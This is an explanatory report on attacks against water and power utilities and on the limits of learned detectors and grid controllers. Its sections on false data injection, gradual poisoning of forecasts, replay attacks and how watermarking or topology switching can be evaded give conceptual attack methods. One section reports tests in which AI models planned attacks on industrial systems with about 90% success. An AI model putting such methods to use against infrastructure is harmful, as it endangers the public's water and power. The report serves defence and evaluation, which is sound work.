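Ordinary precautions made a difference. Many of the damaged devices still had their default passwords, and the remote-access gateways did not require a second proof of identity. Where the computer that displays a substation's status had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to break in and left it undamaged.

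At the smaller plant, the attackers entered through a private APN, a section of a mobile network reserved for one customer's devices. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. The network's settings allowed any device on it to communicate with any other, so an intruder who controlled one could reach the rest. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. Nine days before the follow-up report, the FBI had listed private APNs among the ways to protect cellular modems. A utility that takes this advice also needs to stop the devices on its private network from communicating freely with one another.

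CERT Polska traced the December attacks on the farms and the large plant to infrastructure that overlaps heavily with that used by a hacking group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. Newsday reports that Poland later said the evidence tied the hackers directly to Russian services. It also lists a 2024 attack on a Danish water utility that left some houses without water and a 2025 hack that affected the flow from a Norwegian dam.

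Britain had a smaller incident in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) repeats a Sunday Telegraph report that an attack shut down a power plant for four days. The British government confirmed an incident at a small generator and said that the wider energy system was never at risk. Little else about the attack is public, and the devices the hackers reached have not been disclosed.

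### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

Aircraft and ships regularly encounter interference with satellite navigation, which attackers can cause without breaking into any system. A receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites, and those signals are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns them out with noise so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with imitations so that it calculates a false one. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so delaying one signal by that long makes its satellite seem 300 metres further away. A careful spoofer shifts all the signals consistently, much as an attacker on a power grid alters several meters so that their readings still agree.

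The International Air Transport Association and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported in June 2025 that cases of aircraft losing GPS signals rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. The maritime analysis company Windward found interference affecting nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Ships broadcast their calculated positions to one another, so a ship with a spoofed receiver can appear in the wrong place on the traffic displays of ships whose own receivers have not been spoofed.

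Crews can usually carry on because they have other ways to navigate, such as inertial sensors on aircraft and radar on ships. An automated system needs similar independent sources of position data and a rule for when to stop relying on satellite signals.

### What AI adds for attackers

Attackers have begun to use AI against industrial controllers (PLCs). NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from five US agencies, warns of hackers using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory and programs. The agencies think the hackers are studying their targets and refining their methods to cause disruption later. The agencies do not connect the scripts to the July attacks on water systems. The FBI had seen the activity in those attacks only on PLCs from another manufacturer,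 Rockwell.

AI mainly saves attackers time in learning how the equipment works. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), a security specialist said that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it successfully. The weaknesses are old, but more people can now exploit them, and groups that already could may be able to attack more types of equipment.

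The security company Frenos tried to measure how well AI models can plan such attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes almost 17,000 tests of ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Each model received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps to a given objective. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, but others did much worse.

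An attacker can also ask more than once, so the last column below gives the chance of at least one successful plan in five attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Models | Success per attempt | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% | Over 99% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% | 63% to 85% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% | 89% |
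| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% | 23% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, and the attacker still has to recognise which plan is sound. Even so, repeated attempts narrow the gap between the best models and the open-weight ones, which people can download and run without a company watching for misuse.

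Frenos did not name the models, and it sells security products, so it benefits if utilities are alarmed. The test measured only planning. Nobody carried out the plans against a live plant, where a device might not match its documentation or an operator might intervene. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its technology chief thinks better tools could have raised the scores. Sabin adds that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt service.

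The limited disruption so far is weak evidence about what AI-assisted attackers could do. The July attackers needed little expertise to change passwords on exposed PLCs. In Poland, the attackers had the skill to do more, but security software and operators who responded quickly helped hold them back. The activity that the NSA and its partners described was preparation, so any disruption from it would come later.

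### What utilities should fix first

A water utility with a PLC on the open internet should secure it before paying for a more robust forecasting model. CISA advises disconnecting the PLC, routing remote access through a secure gateway, changing default passwords and keeping a clean backup. The FBI also advises leaving the PLC's key switch, if it has one, in the position that blocks changes to the program. These steps cost little compared with most AI projects, though small utilities may lack the staff for them. They are also largely optional in the United States. Axios reports that the EPA tried to require basic security measures at water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

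The same steps make AI systems safer, because many attacks on models start with access to the equipment that supplies their data. Someone who can rewrite a PLC's memory may be able to falsify the readings that a forecast or state estimator receives, which is how false data injection starts.

A lack of recognised attacks on learned models does not show that the models are safe. Attackers had an easier way in, and few of the utilities they hit are known to have had a learned controller worth deceiving. Suppose that 5 of 100 targeted systems relied on such a model, that attackers would try to deceive it in one case out of three, and that investigators would recognise one such attempt in three. The chance of a recognised attempt at each of the five is then 1/9, so the chance of none at all is (8/9)⁵, or 55%, even though attackers were willing to target models.

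The one-in-three chance of recognition may be too high. Staff report a locked PLC within hours because they cannot log in, but they may mistake a forecast that is slightly wrong every morning for drift. Some manipulation also needs no access to a utility's equipment. Taking every PLC off the internet would not stop a false road sign, a spoofed satellite signal or an instruction hidden in an outage request, because each arrives through an input that the system has to accept to function.

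## Telling an attack from a fault or a change in conditions

Suppose the town's flow meter records a morning peak of 1,200 cubic metres instead of the usual 1,500. A large employer may have closed, the meter may have started to read low, or an intruder may be altering its readings. The record is the same in each case, but the right response is different.

| Cause | Right response | Cost of a wrong diagnosis |
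|---|---|---|
| Employer has closed | Retrain the forecast | Staff who blame the meter replace a good one, and the town keeps pumping 300 more than it needs |
| Meter reads low | Repair it and discard the bad records | Staff who retrain the forecast pump 300 too little and leave 120 in the tank at nine |
| Intruder alters readings | Stop relying on the meter, isolate the equipment and find out how the intruder got in | Staff who replace the meter leave the intruder free to alter the new one's readings |

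Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that operators who mistake an attack for a fault recover badly and leave the system more vulnerable. Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. In weak sunlight, a short circuit between the wires of a solar array may not draw enough current to blow the fuse, so a puzzling reading from a solar farm could come from an old, undetected fault.

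The data alone often can't settle the matter, because a detector sees only a total:

reading - expected reading = real change + fault + attack

Some faults leave a recognisable pattern, such as the flat line of a stuck sensor, but an attacker can imitate both these patterns and real changes in conditions. In a hidden attack on state estimation, a = Hc, the readings match those from a real change in the grid. No test on those readings can separate the two, however well engineers train it. The test can only estimate whether such a change is likely.

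### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare, which makes even a very good detector hard to use. Suppose one hour in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attack hours and 1% of the others. In 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, it will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so about 100 of every 101 alarms are false.

One false alarm every four days is manageable if somebody has time to check it. If a storm raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, operators get about 14 false alarms in three days instead of the usual one or none, while they are also dealing with fallen lines and flooded pumping stations. If attacks are no more likely than before, only about one alarm in 2,000 is real. Attackers may prefer bad weather, and the attacks on Polish energy sites came during snowstorms. But even if a storm made attacks ten times as likely,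 there would be about 200 false alarms for each real alarm.

Operators could raise the alarm threshold for the storm, but they would then miss more attacks. They could also wait for several alarms in a row before responding, since an attack may last for hours. That works in calm weather, when false alarms are scattered, but a storm also produces long runs of false alarms.

A second, separate piece of evidence helps much more. The next table covers the case where staff respond only when two detectors agree, each with the error rates above.

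| Evidence required | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|
| One detector, normal weather | 101 |
| One detector, storm | 2,020 |
| Two detectors, normal weather | 1 |
| Two detectors, storm affects only one | 20 |
| Two detectors, storm affects both | 408 |

Requiring both detectors to agree reduces the share of attacks caught only slightly, from 99% to 98%. But the figures assume the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If the storm makes both go wrong in the same hours, the second prevents almost no false alarms, and there are again about 2,000 per attack. A second detector that reads the same meters is therefore a poor choice.

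### Attack detectors during line outages

An ordinary line outage can make correct readings fail a consistency check that a well-prepared attack passes. If line 1–3 in the triangle of substations trips and the detector's estimator still has the old layout, the rerouted power makes the check give 0.50 - 0 + 0.40 = 0.90, far from the expected zero.

Mohammadpourfard, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring cybersecurity of smart grid against data integrity attacks under concept drift*, pointed out that detectors of false data had neglected events such as outages and would misclassify readings after one. They simulated attacks with and without an outage on a standard 14-bus test grid, using load data from New York. Their method identifies the critical lines to narrow the search, condenses the measurements into fewer variables, and uses statistical tests to check whether the distribution has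 changed as it would after an outage. It significantly improved the accuracy of existing detectors during outages. Agrawal, Sazos and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Power Grid Attack Protection using LightGBM with Concept Drift Detection*, traced part of the problem to models that have only two categories, "attack" and "no attack", and so cannot identify line maintenance.

Another approach is to give the detector the grid's current layout. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) shows that an ordinary time-series detector's anomaly score spiked whenever operators switched a line. In the same test, a method that accounted for the changing layout found all the anomalies without a false alarm. Such a method needs correct reports of which lines are in service, and an attacker may be able to falsify those too.

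Liu, Shen and Li (2025), in *A graph attention network-based framework for dynamic topology change-aware FDIA detection*, measured how much accuracy detectors lose when a grid's topology changes. They again used the 14-bus grid and New York loads, added a 118-bus grid, and compared their own detector with five earlier neural-network detectors. In a weak change, typically a single unimportant line has tripped, while in a strong one an outage has spread over a wide area.

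| Accuracy | No change | Weak change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five earlier detectors, 14 buses | 92–96% | 52–63% | 51–54% |
| New detector, 14 buses | 99.65% | 99.29% | 99.05% |
| Five earlier detectors, 118 buses | 88–94% | 67–92% | 54–72% |
| New detector, 118 buses | 96.50% | 95.82% | 94.63% |

Half the samples were attacks, so an accuracy of 52% is little better than guessing. One of the earlier detectors still caught 99.6% of attacks on the small grid after a weak change, but only because it flagged nearly every sample as an attack. Its precision implies that it flagged about 93% of the normal samples.

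The new detector is a big improvement in these simulations. Its false-alarm rate on the small grid after a weak change works out at about 0.9%. When half the samples are attacks, few of the alarms are false, but if one hour in 10,000 contained an attack, the operator would get about 90 false alarms for each real one.

Electricity prices pose the same problem over longer periods. Many American markets set a separate price at each point on the grid, and the price rises where a line is too full to bring in cheaper power. An attacker who falsifies a line's reported capacity can make the line appear full and profit from the higher price. *Data-Driven Detection of Financially Motivated Cyber Attacks in the Energy Market* (Alsharif, 2026) simulated week-long attacks of this kind on a 140-bus grid. The strongest raised the average price only from $15.60 to $16.20 per megawatt-hour, an increase that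 is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

Alsharif's detector compares each new set of prices with the most similar ones from a normal baseline period. It adds up the evidence of a mismatch much as CUSUM does, but gradually reduces the weight of old evidence so that the alarm stops soon after an attack ends. A separate drift detector compares the baseline with recent prices and rebuilds the baseline when the two have diverged. After a shift in the market, the better of two versions detected 95% of attacked hours and raised false alarms in 12% of normal ones. A similar method with a fixed baseline detected 82%, with false alarms in 52%. Adapting helped, but the false-alarm rate was still higher than the 2.7% recorded before the shift.

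The design treats gradual change as drift and abrupt change as a possible attack. This is a reasonable guess for the average case, but the design could mistake the abrupt effects of a storm for an attack, or miss an attacker who makes changes gradually.

Overall scores can hide such changes in a detector's behaviour. Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026), in *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, warn that a network intrusion detector can keep a good F1 score while swinging between missing many attacks and raising many false alarms. A detector that misses 40 of 100 attacks and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.75, as does one that catches all 100 but raises 67 false alarms. Operators would need to track missed attacks and false alarms separately to notice the difference.

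### Comparing independent measurements

The cheapest extra evidence often comes from a different instrument. In the town, the flow meter recorded 1,200 cubic metres between six and nine. The tank offers a check:

1. Read the tank's volume at six and at nine. It fell from 1,920 to 420.
2. Add whatever the pump delivered in between, which was nothing.
3. The town therefore used 1,500, not 1,200.
4. Compare the gap of 300 with the usual disagreement between the two instruments. If that is about 30, the gap is far too large to be chance.

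Demand has not fallen, so retraining the forecast would be a mistake. If the tank had also shown 1,200, the employer's closure would have been the most likely explanation. The comparison works only if the instruments are separate. If the flow meter and level sensor report through the same PLC, an intruder who controls it can falsify both readings. An operator who suspects this can send someone to read a gauge at the tank.

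An operator can't tell from the tank whether the flow meter is faulty or under attack. To find out, Ahsan and colleagues use software logs, which contain information that physical measurements don't. Human analysts in the industry already combine logs with measurements, but slowly. The researchers partly automated this work for the software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources.

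The method starts from the program variable that holds the suspicious measurement. It traces backwards through the code to find where the value could have come from, and forwards to find which commands to equipment it could have affected. After removing the less relevant steps, it compares the logged events along these paths with patterns that experts associate with particular faults and attacks, and identifies the cause whose patterns match as the most likely one.

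Ahsan and colleagues tried this on five cases, including false data injection, system faults and attacks that corrupt a program's memory. They used one case to examine how the method can reach the wrong conclusion. Five cases are enough to show that the method can work but too few to give a reliable error rate. The method also needs logs that the intruder hasn't altered and access to the program's code, which a small utility may not get from its vendor.

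### Adding a known signal to the controls

An operator can also test whether readings are live by making a small change and checking that the readings respond. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this defence, now called physical watermarking, against replay attacks. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while tampering with the equipment.

The town could do it with its pump:

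1. Each hour, a secret random choice raises or lowers the pumping rate by 10 cubic metres an hour, from its usual 190 to 200 or 180. Call the choice s, which is +1 or -1.
2. The software predicts how much the tank's volume should change that hour, ignoring the adjustment. Call the measured change minus this prediction d.
3. After n hours, it calculates the average of s × d.

If the readings are live, the extra water appears in the tank and the average should be close to 10. Replayed readings don't reflect this week's random choices, so their average should be close to zero. Demand never matches the forecast exactly, and an hourly error of 20 cubic metres gives the average a typical error of 20/√n after n hours of pumping. After 36 hours that is 3.3, so a true signal of 10 is three times the typical error.

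The pump runs for eight hours a night, so 36 hours of pumping takes four and a half nights. An adjustment of 5 cubic metres an hour would disturb the pumping less but take 18 nights, because halving the adjustment quadruples the time needed. A replay that lasted one night would probably go undetected. Systems that take readings every second can run the test much faster.

A stuck level sensor or a pump that ignores commands would also remove the watermark, so its absence doesn't prove an attack. False readings can also contain the watermark. The intruder who adds ten percentage points to the live level signal passes the test because the hourly ups and downs remain intact. Someone who can read the commands to the pump could also add the right response to false readings.

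Higgins, Teng and Parisini (2021) combined watermarking with deliberate changes to the grid to defend state estimation. They wanted the changes to stay hidden from the attacker and have little effect on the grid's operation.

### Changing the network so that prepared data stop fitting

Deliberately changing the grid is known as moving target defence. False data prepared for one layout usually don't fit another. If an attacker prepared a = H_old c and the grid has since changed to H_new, the attack stays hidden only if some other error d gives

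H_old c = H_new d

In the triangle, the prepared attack adds 0.10 to the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3. Suppose the operator opens line 1–3 and records the change in the estimator. The true flows on lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 become 0.50, 0 and 0.40, but the meters show 0.60, 0.10 and 0.40. The 0.10 reading on the disconnected line, equal to 10 megawatts, is five times the meter's typical error and immediately exposes the attack.

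A smaller change may not reveal the attack. Some devices can adjust a line so that it carries, say, 20% less power for the same voltage angles. If the operator did this to line 1–3, the prepared attack would shift the result of the consistency check by only 0.025, less than its normal scatter of about 0.04.

Opening the line would also nearly triple losses in this tiny grid, because losses in a line grow with the square of the flow. And it would make an attack easier for anyone who noticed the change, since with line 1–3 open, altering the meter on line 1–2 alone leaves no inconsistency.

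Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, in *Topology Switching as Proactive Agility Against Adversarial Cyberattacks*, simulated hourly switching between layouts on grids with 39 and 118 buses. They built a library of up to 24 layouts that kept voltages within 5% of normal and lines within their heat limits. A scheduler then chose among them partly at random, giving priority to layouts with low losses that differed from the previous one. Without switching, the standard residual test caught none of the hidden attacks. With switching, it caught 87.5% on the smaller grid and 91.7% on the larger.

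But only 19.5% of the alarms on the smaller grid and 15.5% on the larger were real, and the share would fall further where attacks were rarer than in the simulation. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold to each layout or filtering alarms just after a switch, though an attacker who knew about the filter could strike then.

Line losses rose by 5% to 10% on average. On a grid that normally loses 200 megawatts, that would add 10 to 20 megawatts of continuous loss. Hourly switching would also operate high-voltage breakers thousands of times a year, and Haider and colleagues chose that interval partly to limit the wear. They checked only steady conditions, not the disturbance during a switch, and left operators to exclude layouts that could not survive the loss of another line. A grid operator would have to resolve both issues before trying this on a live network.

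Planned switching between network layouts improved six of the seven machine-learning detectors tested and made one slightly worse. This seems to contradict Liu, Shen and Li's finding that detector performance collapsed when lines tripped. A likely explanation is that planned switching uses a known set of layouts, while failures produce layouts the detector was not trained on.

The defence depends on the attacker not knowing which layout is in use. Haider and colleagues argue that even someone with the whole library of layouts would have to guess. A random guess among 24 layouts would be right about 4% of the time, but an attacker who can read breaker positions, or work them out from the live flows, doesn't have to guess. The researchers leave adaptive attackers, who learn as they go, to future work.

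### How quickly a model should adapt

Detectors and forecasts both have to be updated as normal conditions change, so a patient attacker can shift them gradually with false data. In the earlier poisoning example, false demand records lowered the forecast by 300 cubic metres in 60 days. The table shows how long that attack would take at different update speeds, and how long the model would take to follow a real change.

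| Share of the gap closed each day | Days for the attacker to move the forecast by 300 | Days to absorb 90% of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 30 | 3 |
| One quarter | 60 | 8 |
| One twentieth | 300 | 45 |
| None (frozen model) | Never | Never |

Reducing the model's adaptation speed from a quarter to a twentieth makes the attack take five times as long, but the model then takes more than five times as long to catch up with a real change. The utility therefore can't solve both problems by adjusting the speed.

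Freezing the model also has a drawback, because it can produce many false alarms. Alsharif ran the price detector on six months of real prices from California, treating them as free of attacks, so every alarm counted as false. With a frozen baseline, the detector raised alarms in 33% of the 15-minute intervals, or about 32 a day. Rebuilding the baseline every week cut this to 4%, with 24 updates. Rebuilding it only when the drift detector detected drift cut the rate to 0.6%, or about four alarms a week, with 11 updates. On the simulated prices, however, weekly updates had a slightly lower false-alarm rate (8.4%) than the best drift-triggered version (9.5%), though they needed 18 updates instead of three.

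Fewer updates give an attacker fewer chances to corrupt the baseline. But the California prices contained no known attacks, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't show how many attacks the detector would have missed after 11 updates.

Alsharif also rebuilds the baseline only from recent data that the detector has labelled normal. This excludes the attacks the detector recognises, but any it misses can still enter the baseline. *Robust Graph Autoencoder Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) reports that training on such mislabelled data can lower the detection rate of existing detectors by up to 29%. The detector it proposes lost only 1.6% to 3.7%, even with heavy poisoning and unfamiliar attacks and grid layouts. That design limits the damage from mislabelled training data but doesn't identify which data are mislabelled.

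Another compromise is to let the model adapt within a limit and require a physical check before it goes further. The town could keep a frozen copy of its forecast and let the live version fall no more than 100 cubic metres below that copy until someone has compared the flow meter with the tank. If a large employer closes and demand really falls by 300, a model that closes a quarter of the gap each day reaches the limit on the second day. The check then confirms the drop, and the model can continue adapting. The poisoning attack reaches the limit after 20 days, and the check reveals the attack.

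The limit should depend on how large a change the service can absorb. Suppose the town plans to finish the morning peak with 100 cubic metres above its fire reserve. If the limit is also 100, an attacker who stays just inside it can use up that margin but can't draw down the reserve by this means alone. With a limit of 200, the same attacker could leave the tank 100 cubic metres below the reserve. Each approved change also moves the reference point for the next check, so an attacker who can falsify both the flow meter and the tank level could pass one check after another.

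## Why success in controlled tests does not carry over

Nearly all performance figures for learned detectors and controllers come from simulations, recorded data or test equipment. The test's designer chooses what data the model receives, which attacks to include and whether the sensors work. Nobody controls these conditions in a working utility, and each of them can change the result.

| What a test usually fixes | What can happen in operation | Example |
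|---|---|---|
| Test data resemble the training data | Conditions change | Errors of traffic models rose by 40% to 116% the year after training |
| The list of attacks | Attackers invent new ones | The best older attack evaded learned grid detectors 57% of the time, and a new one 84% |
| Every record has a correct label | Missed attacks enter the records as normal data | Mislabelled training data cut detection rates by up to 29% |
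| All sensors work | Readings disappear, often because of the event itself | Blocking 10% of a grid's buses cut a detector's F1 from at least 89% to below 12% |
| Trials are independent | One cause produces many failures | One attacker cut communication with at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on the same day |
| The opponent follows a script | The opponent studies the defence | Concealing an attack with 4 of 82 sensors cut a water detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12 |

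Tests can also make a danger look greater than it is. Stickers hid road signs from academic models about half the time, but from commercial cars in only 6.67% of cases.

### A small real plant and a large simulated one

Much of the research on detecting attacks on water systems uses data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has real programmable logic controllers and six stages, including chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. According to *SRLR* (2025), the data come from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation followed by four days under attack. About 12% of the 449,919 samples in the test set come from attacks.

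*Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) describes an early detector that found 25 of 34 anomalies, with seven false alarms and an F1 score of 0.812. The test set has hundreds of thousands of samples but only 34 anomalies, so the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 57% to 85%. According to the paper, F1 also gives too much weight to long anomalies and too little to short ones.

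Many later papers used a more generous scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. This is reasonable because an operator may need only one alarm, but it also rewards guessing. If the 34 anomalies were each about 1,600 samples long, a detector that flagged one sample in 500 at random would, on average, be credited with detecting about 96% of the anomalous samples.

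| | Ordinary scoring | Point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attack samples counted as found | 0.2% | 96% |
| Share of flagged samples counted as correct | 12% | 98.5% |
| F1 | 0.4% | 97% |

*Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) also uses random predictions to show the flaw. It calls SWaT flawed and unreliable and urges researchers to stop using it as a benchmark, though this judgment relies partly on a personal communication from one specialist. The rule doesn't inflate every score by much. When *SRLR* applied it to simulated attacks on a grid's frequency control, one weak detector's F1 rose only from 0.34 to 0.35.

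Newer scoring rules have a different weakness. A random detector can score well under some of them if researchers run it many times and report the best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several of these rules on six other benchmarks. With one run, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series. Under a rule called affiliation-F1, the best of three runs came that close on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 runs did so on 98%. This mostly did not happen under rules based on the trade-off between precision and recall.

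Even a strictly scored test can understate the number of false alarms per attack if attacks are more common in the test than in operation. *PhaseNet++* (2026) tests a detector on SWaT without point adjustment, but 546 of its 2,626 test windows (21%) contain an attack. A detector with few false alarms per attack in this test could have hundreds per attack at a utility where attacks are rare.

BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, was a competition between seven algorithms on a simulation of a town's water network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. *PIA* (2026) describes the data as a year of normal hourly readings, six months with seven attacks, and a three-month test with seven more. The attacks lasted between 24 and 110 hours, and most hid their effects by replaying or shifting readings. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) reports that the best algorithm was the only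 one that used a model of the system.

Half of the contest score depends on how quickly a detector notices attacks. The other half averages the share of attack hours it flags and the share of normal hours it leaves unflagged. An alarm that never switches off would score 0.75 out of 1, because it would get full marks for speed and for attack hours. A detector that raised false alarms in 5% of normal hours would lose only 0.0125 points for them, although its operators would get more than one false alarm a day.

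The simulated data were also easier to work with than real readings. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) notes that they contain little noise, which makes anomalies stand out. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) found that after one attack meant to make a tank overflow, the tank returned to its usual cycle at once. A real tank would have needed time to get rid of the extra water. The winning algorithm may also have had an advantage, because a hydraulic model probably fits simulated pipes better than pipes that have corroded for 40 years.

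A power-grid experiment shows how much an inaccurate model can matter. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) built a controller that reduces solar output or car charging when a local grid is close to exceeding its limits. They used the layout of a real German grid with simulated future demand, and the controller received readings from only 10% of the buses (the grid's connection points).

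| Test condition | Reduction in total size of violations | Violations the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grid model, perfect readings | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Accurate grid model, realistic sensor noise | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Line data typically wrong by 5% | 79.6% | 9.2% |

The controller handled sensor noise better than errors in its grid model, so a test that added only sensor noise would have missed its larger weakness. The model's line data are likely to contain errors because utilities often have incomplete records of old cables.

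### Contests to run a power grid

Researchers test learned grid controllers in a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, organised by the French grid operator RTE and its partners. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the main 2020 contest. Each entrant's software, or agent, ran a simulated grid for a week at a time in five-minute steps, changing how lines were connected and how much power plants produced. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than taking no action, and 80 if it got through every week without a blackout. Cutting costs could raise the score to 100.

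The contest had two tracks. The winning score was 59.26 in the track where an opponent disconnected lines and 51.06 in the track where the share of renewable energy varied. The test used energy mixes that the agents had not seen, but all were within the range covered by the training data. Agents could also see the whole grid and simulate an action before taking it, which real operators can do only as far as their meters and models allow.

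The opponent could disconnect only one line a day, for four hours at a random time, from a list of ten (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*). It was more likely to target heavily loaded lines. The agents had already encountered outages on all ten lines during planned maintenance. The organisers also disclosed the opponent to entrants in advance, according to the official contest page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020).

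These limits on the opponent were reasonable, since no agent could survive one that disconnected lines at every step. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which describes the following year's contest, adds that an overly aggressive opponent could make the task unrealistic and discourage people from entering. But the results apply to an opponent with those limits.

Even this opponent lowered the score of an agent that had trained without one. The agent, a leader in an earlier contest with no opponent, scored 58.21 there but 19.10 when Omnes and colleagues ran it in the contest with line attacks. The score of the later contest's winner fell much less, from 71.21 to 61.05. This suggests that practice against an opponent helps, though the comparison includes only one strong agent that had trained without one.

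### When the opponent learns too

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker can study the defence and change the attack to suit it. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested agents from the contests this way in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. They trained an opponent by rewarding it whenever an agent did badly.

The 2020 winner survived all 864 steps of a three-day test without attacks. It lasted 155 steps on average, or 13 hours, against the type of opponent used in the contest when that opponent could attack about every four hours instead of once a day. Against the learned opponent, it lasted 7 steps, or 35 minutes.

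That opponent had full access to the winner's policy, which a real attacker might not get. But keeping the policy secret would be a weak defence, because an opponent trained against one agent was also effective against others. It cut the survival time of the agent that came third in an earlier contest from 451 steps to 98.

Pan and colleagues then tried to make another contest winner more robust by retraining it against different opponents. The table gives the average number of steps it survived.

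| Opponent during training | No attacks in test | Contest's type of opponent | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 44 | 46 |
| Purely random | 746 | 141 | 24 |
| Contest's type | 776 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 419 | 333 |

Training the agent against the contest's type of opponent more than doubled its survival against that opponent but gave no protection against the learned one. Training against the learned opponent helped in every comparison, but Pan and colleagues kept that opponent fixed while the agent improved, and left repeated rounds of attack and defence to future work. An opponent retrained against the improved agent might find new weaknesses.

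False readings can greatly reduce an AI agent's performance. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), agents coped fairly well with random changes to their measurements, but average reward on a power-network task fell by more than 75% when an attacker chose the changes to distort the agents' actions.

Later benchmarks are harder in other ways. *RL2Grid* (2025) runs for a month at a time instead of a week. It also uses standard tasks, because each contest had used different data, which made results hard to compare. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides control of the grid among several agents, most of which can see only their own area.

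In a test on two years of data, the best method for switching connections on a 14-bus grid kept it running 79% of the time, compared with 18% for doing nothing. The test included planned maintenance but no opponent. The same method failed on a 118-bus grid. Adjusting generators was easier, and the best agent for this task kept the larger grid running 67% of the time, compared with 29% for doing nothing. The simulator leaves out very fast disturbances and details of how protective equipment behaves. Results like these are useful for research but fall far short of what a grid operator needs.

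More realistic contests are starting. On 14 September 2026, RTE and its partners launched one built on a 7,000-bus model of the French grid (LF Energy, 2026). Entrants have to work out realistic figures for the power entering and leaving the grid at each point, and later rounds may cover AI control of the grid's layout. In May, *Flatland-rl* (Egli, 2026) announced a contest on rescheduling trains after unforeseen events.

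### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a controller passes every one of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 - p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This is because a controller with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of tests of that length.

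The bound is looser than many people expect. The 2020 contest tested each agent on 24 separate weeks. Even an agent that survived all of them could have a blackout rate of up to 12% a week, or about six blackouts a year. (For small n, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n.)

It also depends on the trials being independent draws from the conditions the controller will meet. Each of these assumptions can fail:

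- **Conditions change.** A pump controller passes 10,000 simulated mornings, none of them in a heatwave, but always fails in heatwaves. With five heatwave mornings a year, its real failure rate is 137 in 10,000, about 46 times the bound.
- **Trials are linked.** The 10,000 trials all come from ten storms, and the controller either copes with a whole storm or fails in it. The sample size is then 10, and the bound is 26%.
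- **Someone chooses the trial.** A controller fails on one input in 10,000. It has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random trials, but an attacker who finds that input can make it fail every time.

More trials of the same kind would not fix any of these problems. The pump controller could pass any number of tests on mild mornings and still fail in a heatwave.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Driving has much more real-world evidence than the grid or water systems. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of about 271 million driverless miles through June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the difference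 was even larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance could move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%, which is too little to explain it. The choice of human benchmark matters more, because it has to match the roads and areas where Waymo operates. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

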